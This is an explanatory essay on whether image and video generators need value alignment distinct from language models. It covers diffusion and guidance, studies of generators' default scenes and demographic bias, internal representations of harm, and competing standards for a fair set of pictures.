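# Do Image and Video Generators Need Value Alignment Distinct from Language Models?

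## How generators work and what aligning them could mean

An image generator is an AI system that turns a written request, or prompt, into a picture. A video generator makes video clips in the same way, sometimes with sound. Well-known image generators include Stable Diffusion, Google's Gemini image models and the image tools in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Advertisers, teachers and artists use them, and so do many people with no professional purpose. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion pictures a week with the company's models.

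Value alignment is the effort to make an AI system's behaviour fit moral and social standards. Much of the work on it concerns language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models on human judgments of their answers, give them written principles and teach them to decline some requests. It is less clear whether image and video generators need value alignment of their own, or whether the methods and standards built for language models are enough. The answer depends on how generators make pictures, and on what people mean by "alignment" and "distinct".

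### From prompt to picture

Many leading generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Developers train them by adding a known amount of noise to captioned pictures and adjusting a neural network until it predicts that noise closely, with the error usually measured as the squared difference between the predicted and added noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this process from pixels into a compressed version of the picture, which required much less computation.

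When a user types a prompt such as "a successful person", a text encoder first converts the words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. In recent generators, this encoder is often an entire language model. The generator in *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) has 5 billion parameters and receives its prompts through a 9-billion-parameter language model that the developers left unchanged. *Lens* (2026) describes a similar design that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS. In this role, the language model passes only internal numbers to the generator and writes no reply, so it cannot directly decline a request even if it was trained to.

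Next the program draws a grid of random numbers. In Qwen-Image-2.0, a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with 64 numbers in each. The central network predicts the noise from this grid and the encoded prompt. The program removes part of that noise and repeats the cycle on the slightly cleaner grid. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, used 40 steps for the full model and only 4 for a version trained to imitate it. Finally a decoder expands the grid into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture from the same prompt, so researchers can study a generator's tendencies by running one prompt many times.

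Some systems rewrite the user's request before generating an image. The Qwen Team trained a second language model, a "prompt enhancer", to turn short requests into detailed ones. They created training examples by removing details such as lighting and background from full descriptions of pictures, and the enhancer learned to reconstruct the full descriptions from the shortened ones. If a user asks for a picture of a successful person, a rewriter like this may add a suit or an office to the prompt before the image network starts work. A narrow picture of success may therefore come from the rewriter rather than the image network.

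Diffusion models also rely on a device that makes them follow the prompt more strongly than plain training would. At every denoising step the program computes:

guided prediction = e(x) + w[e(x,c) − e(x)]

Here x is the noisy picture at that step and c is the encoded prompt. The network predicts the noise as e(x,c) with the prompt and e(x) without it. The difference in brackets is what the prompt changes, and the guidance scale, w, multiplies that change. At w = 1 the formula gives e(x,c), and larger values move the result past e(x,c) in the same direction. If the prediction for one number in the grid is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1.

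Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They wrote it as (1+w)e(x,c) − w e(x), which is the same rule with the weight shifted by one. The version above comes from *GLIDE*, by Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), who trained one network to make predictions both with and without text by blanking 20% of the captions in a final round of training.

Guidance reduces the variety of a generator's outputs. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three overlapping clusters of points, one for each category. As guidance grows stronger, each cluster moves away from the others and shrinks into the region where its category is easiest to recognise. Guidance plausibly has a similar effect on the prompt "a successful person". If the training pictures strongly associate certain scenes with success, guidance would favour those scenes over the many that are merely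 compatible with it, such as a nurse after a good shift or a farmer with a full barn.

Video generators extend the same design over time. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) describes compression across frames as well as within them, and a central network that relates each region to others elsewhere in the clip. *VIGOR* (2026) distinguishes models that produce frames in sequence from models that denoise all frames together, which keeps long clips coherent but is slow. *LTX-2* (2026) denoises picture and sound together. Each extension adds details that a short prompt leaves open, such as how the successful person moves, who obeys them, and what accent they speak with.

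Native image generation departs further from the diffusion method. A multimodal chat model produces the picture itself, without a separate generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image feature as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each piece of the picture from the pieces before it, much as a language model produces words. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E 3 was a diffusion model that the chat model called as an outside tool.

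In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran a prompt for success and 139 similar prompts through four generators, 50 times each. Of the pictures for success, 62.8% showed an adult man in a suit, sitting at a desk in an office. The man, the suit and the desk are unrequested details, because nobody had asked for them. A generator's default is what it tends to show when the prompt leaves a matter open. The study uses the term value instantiation for the concrete scene through which an abstract value such as success becomes recognisable.

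The same study measured how widely scenes vary. Its measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of pictures showing each kind of situation. It equals 1 when every picture shows the same situation and 5 when the pictures are spread evenly over five. The generators averaged 3.46, while answers from a cross-cultural survey, in which people named situations where a given value matters, scored 15.20. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the survey combines answers from many respondents and each generator is a single source. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a native generator, had about as narrow a range as two of the three other models, so diffusion alone does not explain the pattern.

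### Three things called alignment

In much of the technical literature, "alignment" means prompt fidelity, or how closely a picture matches its prompt. *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the word this way. A common way to measure fidelity is to use a pair of encoders to turn the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers, called vectors, and check how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. This method doesn't assess morality, so a faithful picture of a cruel request scores well.

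Others use alignment to mean matching human taste. Developers collect people's choices between pictures and train the generator towards what people tend to prefer. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey of the field, discusses human intentions and preferences together, but the two can conflict. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, used a prompt for a dim street with a barely visible bus, in a mood of loneliness and anxiety. An automatic judge trained on human preferences gave 11.89 to a picture that followed the prompt and 14.56 to an ordinary, pleasant picture of the bus.

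Training an image generator on human preferences does not necessarily align it with human values. In *Embedding an Ethical Mind*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier preference training for image models because it aimed for a better match with the prompt's meaning and neglected human values. The same criticism applies to the training described in the Qwen Team's report two years later. Its human-feedback stage rewards beauty, agreement with the prompt and convincing portraits, and for editing, accurate changes that leave the rest of the picture alone. None of the rewards concerns fairness, dignity or harm, although the team did filter inappropriate pictures out of the training data.

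The man at the desk shows why the separation matters. The picture fits the prompt, since he may well be successful, and it may also look good. Neither fact helps decide whether a generator should produce a man like him six times out of ten.

### What "distinct" could mean

A claim that generators need distinct alignment may be about standards, meaning that the rules for an acceptable or good picture differ from the rules for text. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images after an expert found that some generated diagrams were accurate enough to help a novice with dangerous substances. A separate monitoring model enforces the new standard, which required no change to the generator.

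The claim may instead be that generators need different alignment methods. Wang and colleagues built a second encoder that runs beside the one for the prompt. It converts a principle such as "Please ensure gender equality" into numbers, which the system combines with the numbers for the prompt. This technique suits diffusion models, but they adapted its training objective from one already used for language models, and the generator's parameters don't change.

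The claim may instead be that developers must train the generator itself towards better values. This need not require a new method. The Qwen Team used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, to train both its generator and the language model that rewrites prompts. The team's aims were taste and prompt fidelity, but GRPO is not limited to those aims.

Someone can accept one of these three claims and reject another. For example, they might want image-specific rules but think a filter should apply them. Someone else might think that a single moral standard covers words and pictures, but that generators need their own training because they will not follow the standard otherwise. The phrase "alignment of their own" most naturally suggests the third claim, which usually takes the most resources to act on.

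### The argument for distinct alignment

The case below is a reconstruction, assembled from claims that different researchers make separately:

1. Generators settle questions of value even on neutral prompts.
2. The right standards for pictures differ from those for text.
3. The methods that align language models do not carry over unchanged.
4. An aligned language model in control of the generator does not close the gap.

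So generators need alignment of their own.

In the first premise, a generator "settles" a question if the finished picture contains an answer, even if no deliberation produced it. It is hard to deny that generators do this, and OpenAI's 2025 addendum acknowledges that generated images typically contain many details the prompt does not specify. People can dispute how many of those details involve questions of value. The colour of a desk does not, but the sex of the person behind it, repeated over millions of pictures, more plausibly does.

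In support of the second premise, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues point out that a language model can describe several forms of success in one answer, while a picture has to show one coherent scene. The difference is real, but it may be one of degree. A short story about a successful person also has to give its hero a job and a name, and a generator can return four pictures at once. The premise will also need support from other features of pictures, such as their ability to show a real person doing something that never happened.

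The evidence for the third premise is older. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that image models could not follow a value principle written into the prompt, whereas language models could use one to correct their own answers. Generators have since started using full language models to encode and rewrite prompts, so this problem may be smaller now.

The fourth premise faces the most direct counter-evidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 on prompts designed to elicit forbidden images. Before any filtering, 22.0% of the images from its instant mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7% from the mode that reasons before generating an image. Because those prompts were hostile, the result is weak evidence of what happens with innocent requests such as "a successful person".

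The premises also don't establish that the generator needs separate training. If the first two hold, they support distinct standards, and the third supports distinct methods. Separate training would follow only if every simpler remedy were ruled out, and the fourth premise rules out only one. Checking requests and finished pictures might be enough, or selecting training data more carefully.

### The generator as an instrument

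Opponents can reject the whole argument on the grounds that a generator is an instrument, and that responsibility for its pictures lies with the people who use it and the system around it. A blunt version of this view appeared in January 2026, after users had made undressed pictures of real women with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Soap Central's *We're not kidding* quotes a user of the social network X who compared complaints about Grok to blaming a pen: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." Musk answered that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who upload it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* objected that this treats the system as a neutral tool and puts the whole burden on users. By 14 January, according to Lawfare, Musk was also talking about hacking and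 bugs to fix, which leaves part of the remedy to xAI.

Guo and colleagues offer a better version of this argument. They call generators "instrumental extensions of user agency" and worry about developers imposing their own preferences on people who want to express something else. They accept that a system may have defaults, but want explicit requests to override them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter now named AI as Normal Technology. They argue that trying to build a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. This reasoning applies well to pictures, because the same image of a wounded soldier can be a film prop, a history lesson or a threat, and viewers cannot tell which from the image alone.

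On this view, it makes sense to put safeguards outside the generator, and OpenAI's products already do this by checking the request, uploaded pictures and the result. Outside measures may even broaden a generator's narrow defaults. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues got generators to produce a wider range of scenes by supplying extra scene descriptions without changing the user's prompt.

The pen comparison works best when the user's words already contain the harm, and it works badly for the man at the desk, because the user wrote only three words and the rest came from elsewhere. An instrument theorist can answer that the user was free to write more, or that the company should supply a better rewriter. The second answer is a good one for a company that controls its whole product. It is weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's checks,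 because users can then build whatever surrounding system they choose. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that developers have to work out which belong where.

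## In what sense an image generator can hold values

If some safeguards belong inside a generator, developers need to know what there is in it to align. People who speak of a generator's values may mean at least four things. Suppose a generator keeps answering "a successful person" with a man in a suit:

| Claim about the generator | What it would mean here | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It has defaults that favour some ways of living | Office workers in suits appear far more often than nurses or farmers | Counts over many pictures, from prompts that leave the matter open |
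| It represents what people count as harmful or improper | Its internal numbers differ between scenes people approve of and scenes they object to | Researchers can read the difference from the numbers, and changing the numbers changes the picture |
| It is disposed to prefer some outcomes | It keeps returning to the suit when wording and settings change, even at a cost to prompt fidelity | Consistent results across varied conditions, including some where the result has a price |
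| It endorses something | It presents office life as admirable | Signs that the system separates showing a thing from approving of it |

A system can satisfy one row of the table without satisfying another. A stock-photo catalogue with suited men on its first page has a default but represents nothing. A network may contain detailed information about cruelty and still depict it for anyone who asks. In the claim about defaults, "favour" means only that some ways of living appear much more often than others that fit the prompt equally well, and it doesn't imply intention.

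### Why pictures fill gaps in a prompt

Defaults matter more in pictures than in sentences because a picture usually has to show things that a sentence can leave out. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) give examples in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. "A man counting money in a car" doesn't specify a country, but the banknotes, the number plate and the side of the steering wheel all depend on one. "A monkey cutting a cake" requires a cutting tool, which the phrase doesn't mention. The camera position also carries meaning, since a low angle can make a person look powerful. A realistic picture of "a boss" from the front can hardly avoid showing the boss's sex, age and clothes, all of which an English sentence can omit.

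The contrast between text and pictures has exceptions. Many languages make a writer choose between a masculine and a feminine word for "boss", and pictures can be vague. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest using stick figures, blurred backgrounds and people who face away from the viewer, a strategy they call "ambiguity in, ambiguity out". But blurring can't preserve both readings of "the man picked up the bat", where the bat could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They therefore expect a second strategy, "ambiguity in, diversity out", to be more practical. The system returns a set of pictures that covers the possible readings, so "a boss" yields many different people. Someone still has to make a value judgment, now about which possibilities belong in the set and how often each should appear.

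A language model can also list alternatives within one answer, though over many answers it may be just as repetitive. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that training on human preferences reduces the variety of language models' outputs, partly because the people who rate answers tend to like typical ones. It also finds that some fine-tuned models vary too much. Pictures, then, lack an easy way to leave something unspecified. Whether they are also more repetitive than text is a separate question that can't be answered by looking at a single picture.

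### Measuring how generators picture a value

The most direct evidence on defaults of this kind comes from De Rosa Palmini and colleagues, whose pictures of success appeared in the previous section. They studied which scenes a generator uses to make a value recognisable, whereas researchers who study values in language models usually ask which values a model ranks highest. How a system ranks values does not determine how it depicts them. For example, it might give success and kindness equal weight and still depict success only as office work.

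They took their values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts human values into ten domains, such as achievement, hedonism, security and benevolence. Other researchers have documented the theory's structure in more than 80 countries. The domains contain 56 items, including "successful", "helpful" and "humble", and the team added 14 related ones, such as "generous", to make 70. They turned each item into a positive and a negative prompt, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". Four generators each made 50 pictures for each of the 140 prompts, 28,000 in total. Three of the generators were open-weight models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image) and the fourth was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

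A model that answers questions about pictures described the people, their appearance, the objects, the setting and the action in each one. The researchers turned these descriptions into vectors and automatically grouped similar ones into 121 "visual prototypes", such as a man in a suit at an office desk. A language model then sorted the prototypes into 56 broader situations. A woman in a suit at the same desk would belong to a different prototype but the same situation, office work.

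Their measure of breadth is the inverse Simpson index, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Ecologists use it to describe how many species a habitat effectively contains. Suppose 60% of a generator's pictures show an office, 20% a stage and 20% a library. The squared shares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, and 1 divided by 0.44 is about 2.3. Three scenes appear, but because the office dominates, the variety equals that of about 2.3 equally common scenes.

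For positive prompts, the mean breadth was 4.69 prototypes and 3.50 situations, out of a possible 50. The first number is higher because some of the variety came from changing the people or their clothes while the situation stayed the same. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was the most varied, at 7.64 prototypes, while the other three generators fell between 3.30 and 4.14. The generators also differed widely on some single prompts. The man at the desk was the most common picture of success overall, but FLUX.2 produced a single prototype in all 50 of its attempts, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced the equivalent of 6.7. Generators therefore need not all have an equally narrow picture of success.

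The generators' omissions are more informative about ways of living than the index is. Solitary figures filled 89.0% of the positive pictures, and were the majority even for benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to you. For pleasure, the three most common scenes were women in swimwear on a beach, women lounging in silk robes with wine, and women drinking cocktails by the sea, which together made up 57.8% of the pictures. Dancing, sport and public festivals hardly appeared. Clothes or tools that mark ordinary jobs, such as aprons, lab coats and medical scrubs, appeared in only 1.7% of positive pictures. Men outnumbered women about two to one, and children almost never represented a value on their own.

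When given negative prompts, the generators tended to show a missing value as deprivation, even though a person can fail an exam or neglect a friend while living comfortably. For "an unsuccessful person", they repeatedly produced a man walking through urban ruins, and about a fifth of the pictures contained signs of hardship such as torn clothes. Every picture of "an uncaring person" showed someone alone. Anyone who thinks that poor people can be successful, or that rich people can fail, has reason to object to the association of failure with poverty, whatever its cause.

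The prompt "a successful person" could itself lead the generator to show one person, so the team also tried "a group of successful people" and "an image representing success". The second doesn't mention a person, yet solitary figures fell only from 90.4% to 78.4%, and group scenes rose from 6.7% to 7.7%. Setting, activity and social position also changed little, with statistically significant differences in 3 of 14 comparisons. The wording therefore explains part of the solitude but very little of the setting, activity or social position.

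#### How far the defaults can move

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues also tested how easily the scenes could change. They took the 20 values with the narrowest results and had a language model write 20 missing scenes for each, such as "a group of people of different ages celebrating at home" for success. They introduced the scenes in two ways. The simpler method added the scene to the prompt. The other left the prompt's text unchanged and altered its encoding. It subtracted the encoding of an empty prompt from that of the new scene, scaled the difference, and added it to the unused positions after the user's words. It did this only early in denoising, when the picture's layout takes shape.

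FLUX.2's breadth rose from 3.30 prototypes to 18.7 with the longer prompt and to 21.5 with the second method. Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 improved to between 17.3 and 25.0. The starting figures match each generator's average over all 70 values, so the 20 narrowest values probably started lower.

The size of the increase is less surprising than it looks, because each new set of 50 pictures contained 10 from the original prompt and two from each of 20 different scene descriptions. If each description's two pictures matched a separate prototype, and the 10 original pictures kept FLUX.2's usual spread, the index would be about 23. The result mainly confirms that the generators can draw the missing scenes when given descriptions of them. This rules out the explanation that they cannot depict success in any other way, although their defaults did not change.

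Some associations also persisted when the scene changed. When the team steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 from "a successful person" towards family time, friends or teaching, the people often still wore suits or business clothes. The same scenes without the word "successful" showed no clear sign of formal dress. Steering also lowered that model's score on an automatic measure of beauty from 5.41 to just over 4, while the other two models' scores hardly changed.

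#### The comparison with people

The weakest part of the study is its human benchmark, which was more than four times as broad as the generators' output on the 21 values that both covered. The benchmark came from an older survey in which 441 people in Britain and India were asked to "list typical situations" in which they considered a value important. Each gave between two and seven situations per value. They were not asked to picture a successful person, and someone who thinks success is important in an exam hall may well still draw a person in a suit when asked for a successful one. The researchers also grouped the human answers separately from the pictures and matched the two only through broad labels such as dining out. They acknowledge that the comparison is approximate.

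A fairer test would be to ask 50 people to describe one picture each of "a successful person". Their answers would probably be narrower than the survey's, perhaps much narrower, since people share stereotypes too. The gap is so large that some of it may remain, but the present figures are not enough to estimate how much.

The machine-written descriptions are a smaller concern. In a manual check of 100 pictures, 83 descriptions captured the relevant detail and 17 were correct but coarse, which could make the pictures look more alike than they are. Two other description models ranked the results in nearly the same order, so the comparisons between generators and between values seem sound. None of these limits undermines the basic finding that the generators have strong defaults. The human comparison is relevant to whether those defaults are unusually narrow.

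### What a generator represents about harm

Researchers have looked at models' internal numbers to learn whether a generator carries information about what people find wrong, which counting pictures cannot show. Some of the clearest results concern CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures to match images with text. Several generators, including Stable Diffusion, use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts.

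Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, tested CLIP on pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. They compared each picture's vector with the vectors for two sentences, one about "something positive" and one about "something negative", and chose the closer one. Without any extra training, this worked about as well as an ordinary image classifier trained on all the rated pictures. They then adjusted the two sentence vectors while leaving CLIP unchanged. About 60 rated examples were enough for more than 90% accuracy, and the full set gave 96.3%. So few examples could hardly have taught CLIP what people object to across more than 50 concepts, from harm to discrimination. CLIP must already have learned most of this, presumably from the captions in its training data.

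It is less clear that the information is about morality. When Schramowski and colleagues ran their detector over ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million pictures, it flagged about 40,500. These included real cases of abuse and Nazi symbols, but the largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. It also flagged hundreds of ticks and spiders, which are unpleasant but not improper. Schramowski and colleagues add that the detector may mostly reflect the norms of the people who rated its examples. A finer set of labels might help. *MoralCLIP* (2025) describes pictures as showing virtue, vice or neither on each of five moral foundations, including care and fairness, so cruelty and cheating need not fall on one scale from bad to good.

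CLIP only encodes pictures and text, so these results don't establish that moral information affects what a generator draws. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) provides some evidence that it does. It retrained CLIP on matched safe and unsafe pictures and sentences, so that the model encoded unsafe prompts more like safe ones with a similar meaning. Replacing only Stable Diffusion's text encoder with the retrained one made its pictures more appropriate.

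Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, looked inside Stable Diffusion's image network instead. To find how it represents "female", they first generated pictures from the prompt "a photo of a female face". They then had the generator reconstruct those pictures from noise with the prompt "a photo of a face", adjusting only a vector added to the network's narrowest layer to make the error as small as possible. Because the new prompt didn't mention the person's sex, the vector had to supply that information. Adding the same vector to that layer with another prompt, such as "doctor", produced a picture of a female doctor.

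They found a vector for avoiding sexual content similarly. They generated training pictures from the prompt "a gorgeous person" with an instruction to avoid sexual content, and trained the vector to reproduce the instruction's effect. With the vector added, the generator drew clothed people where the unmodified version had drawn them naked. They also trained a vector against violence, which helped with prompts like "an exciting Halloween party, no violence", where the generator might otherwise have ignored the "no".

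These experiments meet both tests in the table, since researchers could find the information and use it to change pictures. But representing harmful things is different from representing them as harmful. Li and colleagues chose which concepts to look for and decided to suppress sexual content. Their procedure finds a vector for "female" just as easily, and nothing they found inside the network marks one direction as forbidden and another as acceptable. The CLIP result comes closer to representing things as harmful, because a single contrast between positive and negative sorts very different scenes roughly as people do.

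The information also does not restrain the generator. The unmodified Stable Diffusion could represent nudity well enough for Li and colleagues to suppress it, and it used that ability to add nudity when the prompt asked only for "a gorgeous woman". Newer generators that process prompts through a full language model probably receive much richer information about what people approve of, since the language model was trained on people's arguments as well as their captions. That information might not restrain them either, because a network can use information about harm without avoiding harm.

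### Preferring and endorsing

Defaults can persist even in unlikely settings, so the suits that survived steering may not reflect a preference. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 generators on 100 everyday concepts in both familiar settings and odd ones, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. It found many cases in which at least 80% of a generator's pictures shared a feature that no prompt had mentioned. In one example, 98% of the cookies were round.

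Yet persistence is weak evidence of preference, since even a river keeps returning to its bed. A generator that gave something up to reach its favoured result would be stronger evidence, but the defaults described so far mostly disappear when the prompt supplies a different scene. They also depend on settings that are separate from the trained model. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained diffusion models fixed and varied only the sampling procedure, including the strength of guidance and the amount of fresh noise added along the way. In experiments with coloured digits, faces and Stable Diffusion, these choices could strengthen or weaken the models' biases. If an operator can strengthen or weaken a generator's tendency to draw surgeons as men, it is hard to say which strength is the generator's own preference.

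Generators trained to score highly with a reward model, which rates pictures as people might, are better candidates for holding values. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reviews reports that too much of this training makes different starting noise lead to the same high-scoring picture. Other researchers found that adjusting the noise to raise the score could produce pictures that did not reflect the prompt. Such an adjustment sacrifices fidelity to the prompt for a favoured result, but that result is still a kind of picture. A preference about how people live would require the output to depend somehow on what happens after someone sees it, and none of these experiments gives any sign of that.

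There is even less evidence that an image generator endorses what it depicts. Given the same prompt and noise, a diffusion model produces the same picture whether it is meant for a recruitment poster or a satire of office life. It has no separate way to signal approval, and it cannot retract the picture. Viewers may still read approval into a repeated image. One participant in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) feared that generators would spread the idea that a white man is "the ideal, and what everyone should be striving for". This is one person's worry about other viewers, so it doesn't establish how common that reading is, but it shows how viewers could mistake a generator's default for a recommendation.

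### Is it only training data?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that generators merely reproduce the statistics of their training data. If photographs captioned "success" mostly show men in offices, a model trained on them will do the same, and attributing values to it adds nothing to the explanation.

Rassin and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. People rarely write "yellow banana" in a caption, because they expect bananas to be yellow, so captions that omit the colour mostly accompany yellow ones. A generator that learns from such pairs will draw a yellow banana when the prompt gives no colour. Rassin and colleagues tested this on LAION, the public collection on which early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained. They chose captions that left a feature unspecified and compared the real pictures with those that three of these versions generated from the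 same captions. The frequencies of features in the real and generated pictures correlated at 0.73 to 0.88. On average, changing the feature in only 10% to 13% of the pictures would have made the two distributions match. For new prompts, the figure was 17% to 18%.

However, the explanation from data is best supported for generators with some of the weakest defaults. On a scale from 0 (every picture the same) to 1 (all options equally common), the three versions scored 0.63 or 0.64, among the most varied of the 12 generators. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, which have stronger defaults, scored 0.47, but Rassin and colleagues did not compare those two with their training data.

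Later steps can narrow the output further. Developers often speed up a generator by distillation, in which a faster model learns to imitate a slower one. *BiasIG* (2026) found that three distilled versions of the generator SDXL had significantly worse bias scores than SDXL itself. Some of the lost variety can be restored without new data. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) describes a small learned correction that raised FLUX.1-dev's variety on 95 of 100 prompts, with no loss in the average match between picture and prompt. The "bias" in that title is a mathematical offset, not prejudice. Together with the sampling experiments, these results indicate that training data is not the only cause of narrow or biased output, at least for recent and distilled models.

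Claims that generators add bias of their own also need care. Roos and colleagues point out that comparing generated pictures with real-world statistics cannot show whether a model amplified a bias or copied it, since the training data may already differ from the world. They cite an earlier study in which Preethi Seshadri and colleagues traced much of Stable Diffusion's apparent exaggeration of gender stereotypes to a mismatch between detailed training captions and short test prompts. Some exaggeration remained after they accounted for the mismatch.

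Even if all of an image generator's defaults come from statistics in its training data, as a sceptic might argue, it still has those defaults. Likewise, a network that learned about harm from captions still has information about harm. The sceptic's objection does weaken the case for saying that a generator prefers or endorses anything, because statistics explain most of its behaviour without either assumption. However, learning something from statistics does not rule out its being a value, since people also pick up many of their values from what they see around them.

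The usual reply to the sceptic is that a default has the same effect on viewers whatever its cause. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) offers some support. Participants looked at six pictures before answering a question about the group shown. Seeing SDXL pictures increased bias on three of four questions compared with seeing no pictures, while a more inclusive set reduced it on all four. Telling participants that the pictures came from an artist instead of an AI made no significant difference. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people who had seen AI-generated faces rated the same real job candidates as less trustworthy and less worth hiring than people who had seen real, ordinary faces did. Other raters had scored the AI-generated faces at 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness and the ordinary ones at 2.99.

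Both experiments tested short exposure, so they provide little evidence of how long such effects last. They do support the reply on harm, because viewers react to what a picture shows and cannot see the process that produced it. A stock-photo catalogue could do the same damage, so the case for correcting a default does not depend on the generator preferring or endorsing anything.

The right fix also depends on the cause. If the fault lies in the training pairs, captions that state what people usually leave unsaid would help, but they would do little to restore variety lost in distillation. Changing the sampling settings takes almost no work and no retraining, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can change them back.

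## How generators portray people, and what a fair picture would be

To correct a generator that draws nearly every chief executive as a man, a developer needs a technique for changing the images and a target for how many of the executives should be women. Reasonable people disagree about the target. Researchers who audit generators face the same difficulty, because a count of faces is evidence of bias only when compared with a standard.

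### Bias as a property of many pictures

Bias here means a pattern across many pictures from the same kind of prompt, where the set departs from what a fair set would contain. One picture of a male manager isn't biased, since many managers are men. But suppose a generator makes 50 pictures of "a chief executive" and all of them show men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) cites US labour statistics in which women hold 31% of chief executive jobs. If the generator picked each executive at random from that workforce, the chance of getting 50 men would be 0.69 to the power of 50, or about one in 100 million, which is too small for luck to explain the result.

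If a generator always drew the most typical executive, a male majority of 69% would become 100%. Strong guidance has a similar but milder effect. Users may never notice, because each sees only a few pictures and a picture of a man satisfies the request.

### Three standards for the same 50 pictures

One standard of fairness is to match current statistics, which would take 15 or 16 women out of 50. Another is to show equal numbers of men and women. A third is variety for its own sake, meaning that the set should contain many kinds of people, with no fixed share for any of them. Three imaginary sets show how these standards pull apart:

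| 50 pictures of "a chief executive" | Matches US statistics on sex | Equal shares of men and women | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 men and 16 women, all white, about 55 years old and in dark suits | Yes | No | No |
| 25 men and 25 women, otherwise the same | No | Yes | No |
| 30 men and 20 women aged 22 to 85, from many ethnic groups and kinds of business | No | No | Yes |

A developer could provide both equal shares and variety, for example with 25 men and 25 women who differ in everything else. But a set with equal shares of men and women doesn't match real statistics unless the real share is half. Variety also conflicts with matching statistics when the set has to include rare cases. If a set gives ten kinds of executive five pictures each, a kind that makes up 1% of real executives fills 10% of the pictures.

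Matching statistics is less neutral than it may sound, because someone has to choose the statistics. Gupta and Brown had to make this choice for the prompt "cleaner". In the United States, women make up about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, so the researchers used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution about it.

The country used for comparison also matters. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five generators with German employment figures and found that they did not generally exaggerate the gap between men and women, whereas earlier studies using American figures had found exaggeration. But *BAFIS* compared broad sectors, which could hide exaggeration within single jobs, and some of its German prompts used explicitly feminine job titles.

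For many visible features, good statistics are hard to find. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, put the real share of Mexicans wearing a sombrero at 50%, which can hardly be a measurement. They define a stereotype score as

score = max(0, share in the pictures − share in the real world)

The generator FLUX.1 put sombreros on 58.6% of the Mexicans it depicted, but its score was only 8.6 percentage points because the score measures the distance from a 50% baseline. If the baseline were a realistic rate of sombrero-wearing among Mexicans, the score would be far higher.

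Equal shares require no such data, but they give absurd results for anything rare. Dehdashtian and colleagues note that about 0.2% of Iranians wear turbans, so a generator that gave equal shares to people with and without turbans would put one on half the Iranians it depicts. The standard also depends on how people are grouped. OpenAI sorts faces into seven groups, including East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, and equal shares would give those three a combined 43% of the pictures. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) uses only the categories Asian, Black and White, so equal shares would give Asians 33%.

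A generator could also pass a test of equal shares by drawing the same man 25 times and the same woman 25 times. Dehdashtian and colleagues therefore measure variety separately, and found that Stable Diffusion 3 had reduced some stereotypes but that its pictures tended to vary less. Variety does not ensure accuracy, however, because a fully varied set of Vikings would include people who are very unlikely to have been Vikings.

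Each standard suits some purposes. A news story about who runs American companies needs the statistics, a careers poster for a school may well need equal shares, and a film-maker inventing a character benefits most from variety. The prompt "a chief executive" doesn't indicate which purpose the user has in mind.

### Audits of generated people

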